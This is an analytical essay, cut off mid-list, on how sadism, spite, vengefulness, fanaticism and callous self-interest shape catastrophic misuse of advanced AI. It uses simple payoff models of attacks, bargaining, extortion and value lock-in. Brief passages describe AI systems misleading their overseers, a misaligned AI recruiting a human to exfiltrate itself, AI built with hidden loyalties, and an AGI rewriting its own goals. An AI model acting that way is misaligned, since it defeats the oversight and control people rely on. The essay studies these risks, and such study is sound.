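# Which malicious psychological traits make catastrophic misuse of advanced AI more likely

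## The traits and the kinds of catastrophe in question

Malevolence is a tendency to want other people harmed, or to give their well-being no weight. It varies in degree, and nearly everyone has a little of it. Psychologists have long studied malevolent traits in offices, prisons and university laboratories. Research on what these traits would mean in someone with access to very powerful AI is newer and much scarcer. People who would deliberately use AI to cause enormous harm have different motives. Some enjoy other people's suffering, some want to hurt others even when it harms themselves too, some do not care who gets hurt so long as they gain, and some believe that their victims deserve it. Researchers disagree about which of these motives is the most dangerous, and the answer affects who should be kept away from the technology.

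The question goes back largely to Althaus and Baumann's 2020 essay, *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*. They began with Hitler, Mao and Stalin, who they thought shared much the same cluster of dark personality traits, and asked what a similar ruler might do with technology those three lacked. In *Risks from malevolent actors*, the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours refers readers to that essay and says it knows of very little work on the topic.

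### Misuse and misalignment

Misuse is when an AI system causes harm by doing what somebody asks, while misalignment is when the system pursues aims that nobody gave it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), written almost entirely by Google DeepMind researchers, distinguishes the two by who has the bad intent. Its example of misuse is a hacker who gets an AI system to help with cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Its example of misalignment is a system that gives its human overseers confident, convincing answers although it has the information to know that they are wrong. The paper separates the categories because they need different defences. Against a malicious user, a developer can restrict access, train the model to refuse and watch for suspicious requests. Against a misaligned model, the developer has to get the training right and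 then treat the model as an untrusted insider. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the categories can overlap, since a misaligned system might recruit a malicious human to help smuggle it out of the company's computers.

Shah and colleagues define misuse as harm that a user causes against the developer's wishes. That suits a company thinking about its customers, but it leaves out cases in which the developer is the malicious party. *AI-enabled coups*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, puts leaders of frontier AI projects first among the people most likely to stage a coup with AI's help, along with heads of state and military officials. Misuse therefore needs a wider definition that includes harm caused by anyone giving the AI orders, whether a stranger with a stolen password or the developer's chief executive.

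Solving misalignment could make misuse worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, call a system aligned, in a narrow technical sense, if it tries to do what its designers or users want. If people with malicious goals controlled an aligned artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that beats humans at virtually every intellectual task, it would pursue those goals very capably. A misaligned system would be little use to a would-be dictator, since he could not rely on it to carry out his plan. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think the tradeoff between preventing misalignment and preventing misuse varies with the technique and the circumstances, and that some ways of aligning AI need not help misusers. Still, if they are even roughly right, human motives will matter more as alignment techniques improve.

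Malevolent people can also make AI misalignment more likely. They take more risks on average, so Althaus and Baumann expect them to ignore warning signs and skip precautions when they build AI.

### Two routes to catastrophe

A malicious person with powerful AI might commit a single destructive act, such as releasing an engineered disease, alone or with a few helpers. Or he might use his control of the AI to seize power and keep it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, treats these as separate problems in his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Worries Humanity May Not Be Mature Enough for Advanced AI* reports that he calls them "misuse for destruction" and "misuse for seizing power", and that he also lists "autonomy risks" from the AI itself.

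The destructive act requires little rank and few allies. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that biology is by far his greatest worry, because it could do so much damage and is so hard to defend against. He thinks most lone attackers are disturbed and unpredictable, and that the unskilled among them stand to gain most from AI that makes mass killing easier. He adds that advances in biology may one day allow attacks on people of particular ancestries. That would give someone who hates one ethnic group, but has no wish to harm anyone else, a reason to take an interest in biological weapons.

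Seizing power in a coup has normally required the cooperation of many people, any of whom might refuse or reveal the plot. Forethought worries that AI could remove this check. Leaders might replace their staff with an AI workforce loyal only to them, build hidden loyalties into AI systems that other people trust, or keep exclusive access to AI that surpasses the best human experts in weapons development, strategy and hacking. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe a less overt route, in which the people who control AGI use it to manipulate the public into accepting them as leaders.

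Either route could end in an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A plague that killed everyone would qualify. Less obviously, a dictatorship that could never end would too, even if most people lived through it. Althaus and Baumann ask readers to imagine Hitler or Stalin with an obedient AGI and with mind uploading, the hypothetical transfer of a person's mind to a computer. Uploading would spare the ruler from dying, which no tyrant so far has been able to avoid.

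A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything in history. Extinction is not in itself an s-risk, because the dead do not suffer. The permanent dictatorship could well be one if the dictator were cruel, since nobody would be left to restrain him. S-risks can also arise without a human tyrant. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a British charity that works on s-risks, mainly covers AI systems that come into conflict with each other and deliberately create suffering in the process.

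### The dark tetrad and callous self-interest

To describe the malevolent person, Althaus and Baumann borrowed four traits that psychologists call the dark tetrad: Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. (Without sadism, the other traits make up the older "dark triad".)

- **Machiavellianism** combines a cynical view of people with a readiness to manipulate them for one's own ends. A colleague befriends a rival in order to learn something he can use against her when a promotion comes up.
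- **Narcissism** is an inflated sense of one's own importance together with a hunger for admiration. A manager presents the team's work as her own and takes the smallest correction as an insult.
- **Psychopathy** is callousness and a lack of guilt, usually with a reckless streak. A driver dents a parked car, leaves without a note and never thinks about it again.
- **Sadism**, as psychologists use the word, is the enjoyment of other people's pain. A player in an online game ruins strangers' matches because he likes hearing them get upset.

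All four traits vary continuously across the population, and *What is malevolence?*, a follow-up to the 2020 essay, points out that labels such as "psychopath" depend on fairly arbitrary cut-offs. The traits correlate strongly enough that psychologists infer a common core, called the Dark Factor or D, but they remain distinct. According to *Blunted startle reactivity in everyday sadism and psychopathy*, narcissism is the strongest predictor of aggression after an insult, Machiavellianism best predicts how much effort people put into designing online scams, and only psychopathy predicts cheating when the risk is high.

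Of the traits in the tetrad, only sadism involves wanting to harm anyone. Narcissists want admiration, Machiavellians want to come out ahead, and psychopathy is largely a lack of the feelings that hold other people back. They are connected to catastrophe mostly by callous self-interest, which is the pursuit of one's own gain with no regard for the harm it does and no wish for that harm. For example, a landlord who leaves a dangerous boiler in place because a new one costs money is callously self-interested, even though he has no wish to hurt his tenants.

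*What is malevolence?* covers both sorts of person in one definition, "a tendency to disvalue (or to fail to value) others' well-being". The two halves of that phrase describe quite different people, and a little arithmetic brings out how different. Suppose that someone ranks outcomes by adding up his own gain and *w* times the gain of another person:

value = own gain + *w* × other's gain

A kind person has a positive *w*, and the landlord has a *w* of zero. Someone with a negative *w* counts the other person's losses as gains. For example, someone with a *w* of −½ would pay £100 to make a stranger lose anything over £200, while the landlord would pay nothing. A person's *w* can also depend on who the other person is, so the same man may have a large positive *w* for his children and a sharply negative one for his former business partner.

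### Wanting the harm itself

The meaning of the sign of *w* depends on the distinction philosophers draw between terminal and instrumental preferences. A person has a terminal preference for something if he wants it for its own sake, and an instrumental one if he wants it as a means to something else. An observer might at first be unable to tell apart two torturers who differ in this way. One wants information, so he stops when the prisoner talks, or never starts if a bribe will work. The other wants the prisoner's pain for its own sake, and a quick confession disappoints him.

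That difficulty affects much of the evidence on sadism. Buhler (2025), in *Understanding Sadism*, gives the example of a bullfight, where indifference to the bull plus a taste for spectacle would explain the crowd's cheering as well as sadism would. Buhler has the same complaint about some of the questionnaires. One standard item asks whether watching a fist-fight is exciting, which it may be for someone who has no interest in the pain. Another asks whether the respondent has humiliated people "to keep them in line", which is on its face an instrumental reason.

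Buhler's remedy is to define sadism as an intrinsic preference for there to be more suffering, at least in some contexts, whether or not the person gets any pleasure from it. Psychologists instead define sadism by enjoyment. *Examining motivational profiles in the dark personality tetrad*, a 2025 paper, defines it as "a tendency to enjoy cruelty", and other papers use similar words. Someone who wants a murderer to suffer, tries to bring it about and feels only that justice has been done is a sadist by Buhler's definition but not by the psychologists'. A fan who finds fist-fights thrilling but would be equally happy watching staged ones may score as a sadist on a questionnaire, but is not one by Buhler's definition.

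Buhler's wide definition of sadism makes sense for catastrophes, because what matters to the victims is whether somebody would make them suffer, and pleasure is only one reason for doing so. But it groups people who enjoy others' suffering with moralists who think wrongdoers deserve to suffer, and the two would behave differently. A moralist who learned that a prisoner was innocent would no longer have a reason to hurt him. Buhler concedes that it may be worth separating these cases for practical purposes, and I think comparing motives is one such purpose. The most useful definition for that comparison is somewhat narrower than Buhler's. It defines sadism as wanting others to suffer for its own sake, usually because one enjoys it, which excludes the moralist.

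### Spite

The word "spite" has similarly come to have different meanings. Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, use a biological definition, in which an animal is spiteful when it reduces its own fitness, roughly its reproductive success, in order to reduce the fitness of others. If the harm directly benefits the animal, they call the behaviour selfish. Fulker, Forber and colleagues (2021), in *Spite is contagious in dynamic networks*, define spite more briefly as "costly behavior that harms others". An everyday example is a neighbour who pays for a tall fence only to block the view from next door. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* notes that such behaviour is rare in other animals but surprisingly common in humans, and therefore distinguishes human,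 psychological spite from the evolutionary kind.

Economists often use the costly-harm definition too, but not always. Kimbrough and Reiss (2012), in *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness*, gave people repeated chances to harm anonymous strangers at no cost to themselves, and called it spite when they did. This seems reasonable, because it is hard to see why an act must be costly to be spiteful. The cost is still useful as evidence, since a person who pays to hurt someone is presumably not doing it for the money.

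Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, writing about AI systems in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it has a terminal preference for frustrating what others want. The agent doesn't have to lose anything by acting on that preference. Its spite may be directed at everyone, at members of a particular group, or at those who have wronged it. An office worker who deletes a colleague's files on his last day, with nothing to gain or lose by it, is spiteful by this definition but not by Fulker and colleagues'. A shopkeeper who sells milk at a loss until the shop across the road closes is not spiteful, because he wants its customers. Patel and colleagues wouldn't call him spiteful either, since he recoups his losses.

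In practice the definitions apply to many of the same people, because anyone with a negative *w* will accept some cost if the harm to others is large enough. Spite is therefore best understood as wanting to harm or thwart others for its own sake, even at a cost to oneself.

Buhler uses the term "spiteful sadism" for cases where a sadist wants his victim to suffer because one of her goals or principles has failed. Buhler's example is a person who eats more meat than he otherwise would, and talks loudly about how good it is, to enjoy a vegetarian's distress. A cook who secretly adds beef stock to her soup, wanting only for her principle to fail, is spiteful but not sadistic. A spiteful sadist would need her to find out. Buhler thinks the two barely differ in practice, and most spiteful people probably do want to see their victims suffer. The difference is clearer in extreme cases. A purely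 spiteful person could get some satisfaction from burning a dead rival's unpublished novel, although this can no longer hurt the author.

### Vengefulness and retributivism

Vengefulness is a disposition to harm people one believes have done wrong. For example, a man who loses his job might spend the next year trying to wreck his old manager's reputation. Vengefulness differs from spite in that the avenger believes he is justified and may lose nothing by his actions. Retributivism is the belief that it is good in itself for wrongdoers to suffer, even if their suffering deters or reforms no one. A retributivist might feel that the world would have been better if an old war criminal had died in a cell instead of comfortably in bed, even though he could no longer harm anyone. *What is malevolence?* separates vengefulness from retributivism because one is a trait and the other a belief, which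 a mild person can hold and a vengeful person may never have considered. Macé and colleagues list them together as a single variety of spite.

Macé and colleagues accept that vengefulness probably arose in humans because a reputation for hitting back keeps enemies away. But they cite a 2019 review by Jackson and colleagues which suggests that people don't have deterrence in mind when they take revenge. Buhler quotes some of the review's findings. When people decide how severe a punishment should be, they attend more to whether it fits the offence than to whether it will prevent another, and players in economic games take revenge on partners they know they will never meet again. Revenge can therefore be a terminal motive for the person who has it, rather than an instrumental one, even if it has a useful origin. Hunger is similar, since it exists to keep us alive but people don't eat cake in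 order to survive.

### Beyond the tetrad

The dark tetrad does not include spite or vengefulness as separate traits. Althaus and Baumann chose the tetrad because it seemed especially relevant and psychologists had studied it extensively, though they mentioned spitefulness as part of the common core of dark traits. Later writers have wanted a longer or different list. *What is malevolence?* suggests that the tetrad may be a poor way to capture malevolence, because its components overlap and partly reflect historical accident, and asks which dark traits matter most for existential and suffering risks. Diao (2024), in *Reimagining Malevolence*, also argues that the tetrad is not the best model. The Center on Long-Term Risk now studies malicious tendencies in AI language models and gives spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness as examples, of which only sadism is in the tetrad.

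Some of the relevant motives may not be personality traits. Ideological fanaticism combines absolute certainty, a division of humanity into good and evil, and a willingness to use any means. It may lead people with ordinary personalities to want terrible things to happen to people they consider evil.

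## Theory: what each motive would lead a person to do with powerful AI

Suppose that a criminal is deciding whether to shut down a hospital's computers and demand a ransom. Let *b* be what he would gain, *c* what the attack would cost him in effort and in the risk of prison, and *H* the harm to the patients. If *w* is again the weight he gives to other people's welfare, he attacks if

*b* − *c* − *wH* > 0

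Suppose, for illustration, that *b* = 1, *c* = 8 and *H* = 1,000. A callous criminal would lose 7 by attacking, so he refrains. A malevolent one with a *w* of −0.01 gains 10 from the patients' suffering on top of the ransom, so he comes out 3 ahead and attacks. If an AI system does most of the work and cuts *c* to 0.5, the callous criminal would gain 0.5, so he attacks as well.

AI might also make the attack bigger without making it cheaper, for instance by letting the attacker hit ten hospitals at once. The extra damage neither attracts nor deters the callous criminal. But someone with a very slight desire to cause harm, who would not have attacked one hospital, would now attack ten. The table gives each person's net gain from attacking.

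| Person | One hospital, cost 8 | One hospital, cost 0.5 | Ten hospitals, cost 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind (*w* = 0.01) | −17 | −9.5 | −107 |
| Callous (*w* = 0) | −7 | 0.5 | −7 |
| Slightly malevolent (*w* = −0.001) | −6 | 1.5 | 3 |
| More malevolent (*w* = −0.01) | 3 | 10.5 | 93 |

Making harm easier therefore brings in the callous, while increasing its possible scale brings in people who want harm, including those who want it only a little. A person attacks when their *w* is below (*b* − *c*)/*H*, which approaches zero as *H* grows. If the possible harm is large enough, almost everyone with a negative *w* would attack and almost nobody with a positive *w* would, even when *w* is close to zero.

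Punishment deters a callous criminal more easily than a more malevolent one. The callous criminal gives up once the expected cost exceeds the ransom of 1, no matter how many patients would suffer. Deterring the more malevolent criminal takes a cost above 11 for one hospital and above 101 for ten. A court can only punish one man so much, but a powerful enough weapon might let him do almost unlimited harm, so at some point no punishment would be enough. A defence that makes the attack less harmful could still deter him. If backup computers reduced *H* to 100, he would lose 6 by attacking at the original cost. The backups would deter the callous criminal only if they also made the hospital less willing to pay.

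The model assumes that a person who wants harm is attracted to it in proportion to its scale. This may not be true of real people. A sadist might be as satisfied with a hundred victims as with a million, in which case greater scale would not tempt him. A person's *w* also varies with the victim. Someone who hates only one enemy has no reason to want a plague that might also kill his own children. But some people seem to have a negative *w* even for innocent strangers. The Association for Psychological Science's *Everyday Sadists Take Pleasure In Others’ Pain* reports that sadists in one experiment spent extra time and energy to blast a harmless opponent with noise.

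Ideological fanatics are harder to fit into the model because they may expect rewards that nobody else believes in. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on the dangers of fanatics with advanced technology, mentions interviews with failed suicide bombers suggesting that many literally believe in heaven and hell. For someone with that belief, *b* includes eternal bliss, and no earthly punishment can make *c* large enough to outweigh it.

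### Living victims and dead ones

A sadist and someone who is omnicidal, meaning that he wants to kill everyone, might have equally negative values of *w* and still want opposite things from AI, because the sadist needs his victims alive.

A sadistic ruler who gets one unit of satisfaction for each year that a prisoner suffers would give up forty units by killing a prisoner who could have lived another forty years. Sadistic rulers have killed a great many people, but they could always find more victims. A ruler who killed everyone would have no one left to hurt. A sadistic ruler with powerful AI would therefore want to use it to keep his victims alive, perhaps for much longer than a natural lifetime, and would try to stop anyone else from releasing a deadly plague. Vaccine stockpiles, which are a good defence against an omnicidal attacker, would not protect people from him.

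Fanatics could want either outcome, depending on what they believe. The essay on fanaticism cites Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that tried to create a global pandemic to "redeem" humanity. It also discusses the risk that fanatics who believe evil people deserve to suffer forever might use advanced AI to build something like hell for them. Most religious believers would regard this as blasphemy, as the essay acknowledges, because Christianity and Islam reserve that judgement for God. The danger would come from people who misread their religion, or from secular fanatics with a similar hatred of traitors or class enemies.

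Pure spite could also lead a person either to kill people or to keep them alive. Most people badly want to live, so killing them frustrates one of their strongest preferences, but only once. A spiteful person might prefer to keep them alive and thwart them repeatedly.

Callous self-interest gives a person no reason to want extinction, because he would die too. His own life is part of *c* for such an attack, and AI can't reduce that part unless it gives him a safe place to hide. Making attacks easier should therefore tempt callous people into extortion and coups much more than into deliberate attempts to end the world. A callous person who did cause extinction would probably do so through a gamble that went wrong.

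### Recklessness in developing AI

The gamble might well be developing AI itself. Suppose a company director believes his new system has a 5% chance of killing everyone, and that otherwise it will make him enormously rich. He values the riches at 1 and his own life at 10. If he is callous, he gives no weight to the other eight billion people, so his expected loss is only 0.5 (5% of 10). That is less than his expected gain of 0.95, so he launches the system. If he valued each stranger's life at even a millionth of his own, their deaths would count as 80,000, and a 5% chance of them would add 4,000 to his expected loss, so he would not launch it.

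This is a reason to worry about callousness in AI developers even if none of them wants to hurt anyone. Althaus and Baumann also see a taste for risk in malevolent people, especially psychopaths, which is a further reason to worry. A director who enjoyed the gamble might go ahead even if he valued his own life at 30, which would make his expected loss larger than what he stood to gain.

A would-be dictator, however, needs a system that obeys him, so he might be more careful about misalignment than a kind but absent-minded rival. People who care about strangers also take terrible risks, often because they expect the technology to help those strangers or believe that a worse competitor will build it first. And the most impulsive psychopaths are probably not the ones to worry about. Althaus and Baumann point out that a standard checklist for psychopathy measures two groups of traits. The first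 is cruelty, manipulativeness and lack of guilt, and the second is impulsiveness, reactive anger and a lack of realistic goals. They think people high in the first group and low in the second are probably more dangerous than people high in both, because the former can control themselves and avoid detection.

If so, the malevolent people who end up in charge of AI may be more patient than malevolent people in general, and we can't learn much about them from evidence about the average psychopath's risk-taking. Their callousness would still matter, because even a very patient person can accept a risk that falls mostly on others. Althaus and Baumann are only somewhat confident that malevolent leaders are linked to reckless decisions and other broad dangers, and they call the evidence for this fairly weak.

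### Bargaining and war

A person who controls powerful AI may have to deal with others who also control it. They could reach an agreement or go to war, possibly with their AI systems fighting for them.

Suppose two parties have to divide 100 units of something valuable, such as territory or computing power. A war would destroy 40 units and leave each party with 30. If neither is spiteful, each will accept any share of at least 30, so they can agree on any division that gives each party between 30 and 70.

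Spite narrows the range of agreements that both parties will accept. If each party subtracts half of the other's payoff from his own, he will accept peace only if his share of the 40 units it saves is at least half as large as the other's. He therefore insists on at least a third of them, or about 13, and the acceptable range shrinks to about 43–57. If each subtracts all of the other's payoff, he insists on at least half of the saving, so the only possible agreement is 50 each. If they are any more spiteful, both insist on more than half, so no deal is possible and they fight, although each would get 20 units more from an equal split than from fighting.

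Macé and colleagues describe the same effect without the numbers. Spite makes war seem less bad, because the enemy's losses partly make up for one's own, and makes victory more appealing, because the loser ends up with less. They add that spite could keep AI systems that share human goals from joining forces against those that don't. Callous self-interest has none of these effects. A party with a *w* of zero doesn't care what happens to the other side, but can still agree to any split between 30 and 70.

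The parties could still fight even though a range of 43–57 includes an equal split. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton draws on James Fearon's work to explain how rational parties can end up in wars that both would rather avoid. They may not know how strong the other side is or how willing it is to fight, they may be unable to trust each other to keep an agreement, or they may each commit in advance to incompatible demands. When the range of acceptable deals is wide, the parties can still reach a deal despite some of these problems. For example, if a party means to offer an equal split but misjudges the situation and offers 40, it will still get a deal if the other side accepts anything above 30, but the same mistake will start a war if the other side insists on 43.

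Clifton also considers pure spite, in which one party behaves as though its only aim were to minimise the other's payoff. He thinks this extreme case is quite unlikely, and that the main danger of milder spite is that it makes the ordinary causes of war worse.

Vengeful people may be peaceful at first and become much harder to bargain with later. Two vengeful parties who have never harmed each other can agree on any settlement from 30 to 70. After the first attack, each may start to count the other's losses as gains, and the range could shrink to a single point when they most need an agreement. Clifton describes a worse version, unforgivingness, in which a party that fails to get the settlement it wants would rather punish the other side forever than accept a different one.

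Fanatics may fail to reach a peaceful settlement because they refuse to divide what they are fighting over. The essay on fanaticism mentions the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem, the third holiest site in Islam, which stands on the Temple Mount, the holiest site in Judaism. Suppose that war would give each side a 30% chance of winning such a site outright, with a 40% chance that it ends up in ruins. To someone who sees no value in half a holy site, a 30% chance of all of it is better than any split. The two sides could in principle avoid war by drawing lots, but as Clifton notes, the loser would have no reason to give up unless something bound him to honour the result.

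### Whether some spite is useful

So far both parties have been equally spiteful. If only one of them is, he may benefit. Suppose he values his own payoff minus the other's, while the other party is merely self-interested. The spiteful party insists on at least 50, but the other will still settle for 30, so the spiteful party can get anywhere from 50 to 70. If they meet in the middle, he gets 60 instead of 50 without a fight.

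Macé and colleagues call this using spite as a commitment device. People have less reason to cheat someone who would rather fight than be cheated. This spite protects him only if others know about it, and evolutionary models suggest that preferences about other people's welfare don't spread when nobody can observe them. Others fear agents that truly want revenge, so evolution or training may favour such agents even if they have no strategy in mind.

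Rose McDermott, a professor of international relations, and two colleagues apply a similar idea to countries. According to the Watson Institute's *'Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It'* (2017), they think deterrence rests on the emotional drive to take revenge after an attack, which earlier theories left out. For example, after a nuclear attack has destroyed a country, retaliation won't bring anyone back, so a purely calculating government might not retaliate. An enemy has much more reason to hold back if it expects furious survivors to retaliate anyway.

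An AI system might deliberately make itself vengeful. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) suggests that an AGI could have reasons to rewrite its own goals to become better at bargaining, making threats and resisting blackmail. As with human spite, this would help the AGI only if others could at least partly observe its goals.

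Macé and colleagues accept that spite can have protective value, since rivals may offer worse deals to an AI system with decent aims if it seems less spiteful. They expect this effect to be small, because the rivals may not know how spiteful the system is, or may have fixed their policies beforehand. On balance, they think reducing spite is moderately more likely to do good than harm. They also want AI systems to be able to punish bad behaviour to deter it, but not to want the offender to suffer.

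That distinction seems to answer most of the case for spite. A self-interested party could get the same protection as a spiteful one by adopting a firm policy of refusing any offer below 50. If this policy proved incompatible with a firm policy on the other side, the self-interested party could look for a compromise, whereas the spiteful party would not want one. Humans might find it hard to stick to such a policy without anger, because refusing 45 means accepting 30. AI systems may find it easier. Clifton suggests that they could let others inspect copies of themselves to verify their commitments, although he warns that stronger commitments could also make clashes between incompatible demands more common.

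At best, the argument defends only spite that responds to mistreatment. Someone who hurts people whether or not they have wronged him gives them no reason to treat him well, so the argument does not defend sadism or a general wish to harm others.

### Threats and extortion

Malevolence can make a threat more credible. Suppose the hospital refuses to pay the criminal's ransom. He now has nothing to gain financially, so *b* is zero. If he is callous, carrying out the attack would leave him 8 worse off, and the hospital might guess that he is bluffing. If he is malevolent, with a *w* of −0.01, attacking would still leave him 2 better off, so the hospital should believe him.

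But the malevolent criminal would also come out 2 ahead by attacking after the hospital had paid, so a hospital that knew this would have no reason to pay. The essay on fanaticism similarly suggests that fanatics' threats are more credible than their promises, because the people they deal with know that the fanatics consider them evil. It cites Nazi Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union less than two years after the two countries signed a non-aggression pact.

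The most effective extortionist may therefore be a callous person who can bind himself to carry out the threat if the victim refuses and to drop it if the victim complies. AI could make this possible if it can make commitments that nobody can reverse. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives an example in which Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources, even if she has no desire to hurt animals.

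Forethought thinks that even a small risk of such threats being carried out could greatly reduce the expected value of the future. This is especially likely if terrible things take far fewer resources to produce than the good things that would make up for them, or if they matter more. Always giving in to threats wouldn't be enough to solve the problem, because good people are less likely to make threats themselves and so might lose most of what they own to people who do.

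Preventing this by law, as we mostly prevent blackmail today, would require a strong legal system. Forethought doubts that all parties would agree to one, or that it would last. But it says that it has not studied the subject in much depth, and that very little has been published, partly because writing about threats may encourage people to make them.

Althaus and Baumann expect malevolent people to be more willing than others to make threats. They cite research linking all three dark triad traits to "hard tactics" at work, including threats of punishment. But bullying colleagues is very different from ruling with an army of AI systems, and most threats at work presumably serve the bully's career. The research is therefore better evidence about callous extortion than about people who want to carry out their threats.

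Whether an extortionist is callous or sadistic could affect whether a proposed defence against threats would work. Clifton describes giving an AI a "surrogate goal", so that it responds to a threat to do something harmless, such as simulating clouds, as it would to a threat against what its owner cares about. A callous extortionist has no reason to object, because he can threaten to simulate clouds and get the same payment, and he does no damage if the deal falls through. A sadist would not be interested in making that threat, because clouds can't suffer.

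### Locking in values

A ruler with powerful AI might be able to make his own values permanent. Buhler argues that malevolent people would be more likely than others to try this. Someone with good intentions and a little humility would want later generations to be able to correct his mistakes, and someone who built a harmful AI out of carelessness would probably not have gone to great lengths to make it last.

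Rulers have wanted this before. The pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every Egyptian god except one and tried to erase the names of the others. He named one of his monuments "Sturdy are the Monuments of the Sun Disc Forever". After he died, the Egyptians gradually went back to their old gods and pulled down many of his monuments. An obedient AI that could still enforce his decrees might have stopped them.

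Buhler adds that bad engineering might undermine good values more than malevolent ones. An AI with a slightly wrong idea of human happiness might miss most of what makes life worthwhile, whereas one with a slightly wrong idea of what Hitler wanted could still be a catastrophe, possibly a worse one than Hitler would have chosen.

However, malevolence may not be what makes people want to lock in their values. Akhenaten seems to have been a believer, and the Nazis' "Thousand-Year Reich" expressed ideology as much as cruelty. Fanatics are certain they are right, so they see nothing to gain from letting later generations reconsider. A sadist who cares only about his own enjoyment has no obvious reason to care what happens after his death. He would want to stay in power for as long as he lived, which might be a very long time if technology extended his life, but he would not need to make his successors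 sadistic.

A callous ruler might have still less reason to control everything forever. The essay on fanaticism suggests that most people, if they were thinking only of themselves, would be happy with a galaxy or two, while fanatics tend to want the whole universe to conform. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025) argues that people with dark traits often treat others badly because they gain from it. Someone who already rules the world and has everything he needs gains much less, so he might become kinder once he felt secure.

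This is a reasonable hope for callous people, but not for people who want the harm itself. A sadist would still enjoy cruelty as much after he had taken power, and would have far more opportunity for it. Forethought names sadism and revenge as the human motives most likely to lead to truly evil acts, and expects the people who would seize power to have more dark traits than average.

Another hope is that a ruler with a superintelligent adviser would learn more, think things over and change his mind. This might work on a vengeful man who had been wrong about who betrayed him, but it is less promising for fanatics. *David Althaus's Shortform* calls it plausible that some of them would regard giving up their beliefs as the greatest possible evil, and would use AI to make the world fit those beliefs instead. The essay on fanaticism imagines a theocratic ruler in 2040 who has had thousands of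 people tortured and executed. To change his mind, his AI would have to persuade him that his life's work had been a series of pointless atrocities, and an AI devoted to his wishes might decide to spare him the pain. Learning more may not change a sadist either, because he may already know everything relevant about his victims, including how much they suffer, and enjoy their suffering.

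## Theory: rare motives, common motives and which matter most

A sadist who controlled the world might be the worst ruler imaginable, but few people would rule that way, and most of them will never get the chance. The total risk from a motive depends on how many people have it strongly enough to act on it (frequency), what share of those people can get the means (access), and how much harm each of them would do (severity). As a rough formula:

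expected harm = population × frequency × access × severity

A rare motive can still matter if the population is large enough. Suppose a billion people use an AI system that could help make a biological weapon, and 1,000 of them, or one in a million, want to kill as many people as possible. If the system's safeguards, the police and the would-be killers' own incompetence stop 999 of every 1,000, one succeeds on average. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. With half as many would-be killers, it would be 39%.

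Frequency and access may also be linked. Gizmodo quotes Amodei as saying that AI will raise the "disturbed loner" who wants to kill people to the level of a PhD virologist. If so, AI will increase access most for the people who would misuse it. But Axios quotes him as accepting that many terrorists are fairly well educated, so a lack of education can't be the only thing that has held them back.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

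The best-known argument for worrying about rare motives is in Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball, so continued progress will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

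Bostrom's main example starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Luckily, a nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a bomb by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. He thinks hundreds of people would each have destroyed at least one city.

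Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for the small fraction of humanity who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. He suggests that their motives might include ideological hatred, nihilism, revenge, delusion or mental illness, extortion, and curiosity about what would happen. He groups these people together because they could all cause the same destruction, but their psychology differs. An extortionist is callously self-interested and might prefer never to carry out the threat, while someone who is merely curious may not want to hurt anyone.

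Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide, but he offers no data for this. The argument doesn't depend on an exact number, because the more destructive a weapon is, the fewer people are needed to cause a catastrophe. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people could build a nuclear bomb in a year, but Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years if the same five people could make a disease that killed billions.

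Common motives matter more when only a few people have the means. Suppose ten countries have nuclear weapons. If only one leader in a million would start a nuclear war, the chance that any of the ten would do so is about one in 100,000. But if the side that struck first could destroy all the enemy's weapons, an ordinary leader might attack out of fear alone. If one leader in ten would give in to that fear, the chance that at least one of the ten would attack is 65%.

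Ordinary selfishness can also do great harm when everyone has the means. Bostrom imagines an action that saves whoever takes it a little money but would devastate civilisation if half the world took it. He thinks a saving of under 1% of a person's income might be enough to tempt half the population. These people would not be malevolent, and most would care about others to some extent. If people became altruistic enough that it took a saving of 2% to tempt them, this would prevent the disaster only if the action saved them between 1% and 2%.

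Which motives matter most depends largely on who controls the most dangerous AI systems. The rarest motives are a serious concern if anyone can use these systems, but if a few companies and governments keep them to themselves, the ordinary ambition and fear of their leaders matter more.

### Who would press the button

Bostrom says little about the people in the residual. Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, complains that researchers had studied dangerous technologies much more closely than the people who might use them, and had lumped together "terrorists", "psychopaths" and "rogue states". A world full of peaceful people with many doomsday weapons might be safer than a world of psychopaths with one. Torres describes four kinds of people who might want to end the world if they could:

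- **Apocalyptic terrorists** believe that the world must be destroyed in order to be saved.
- **Ecological extremists** believe that humans must die out so that the rest of nature can survive.
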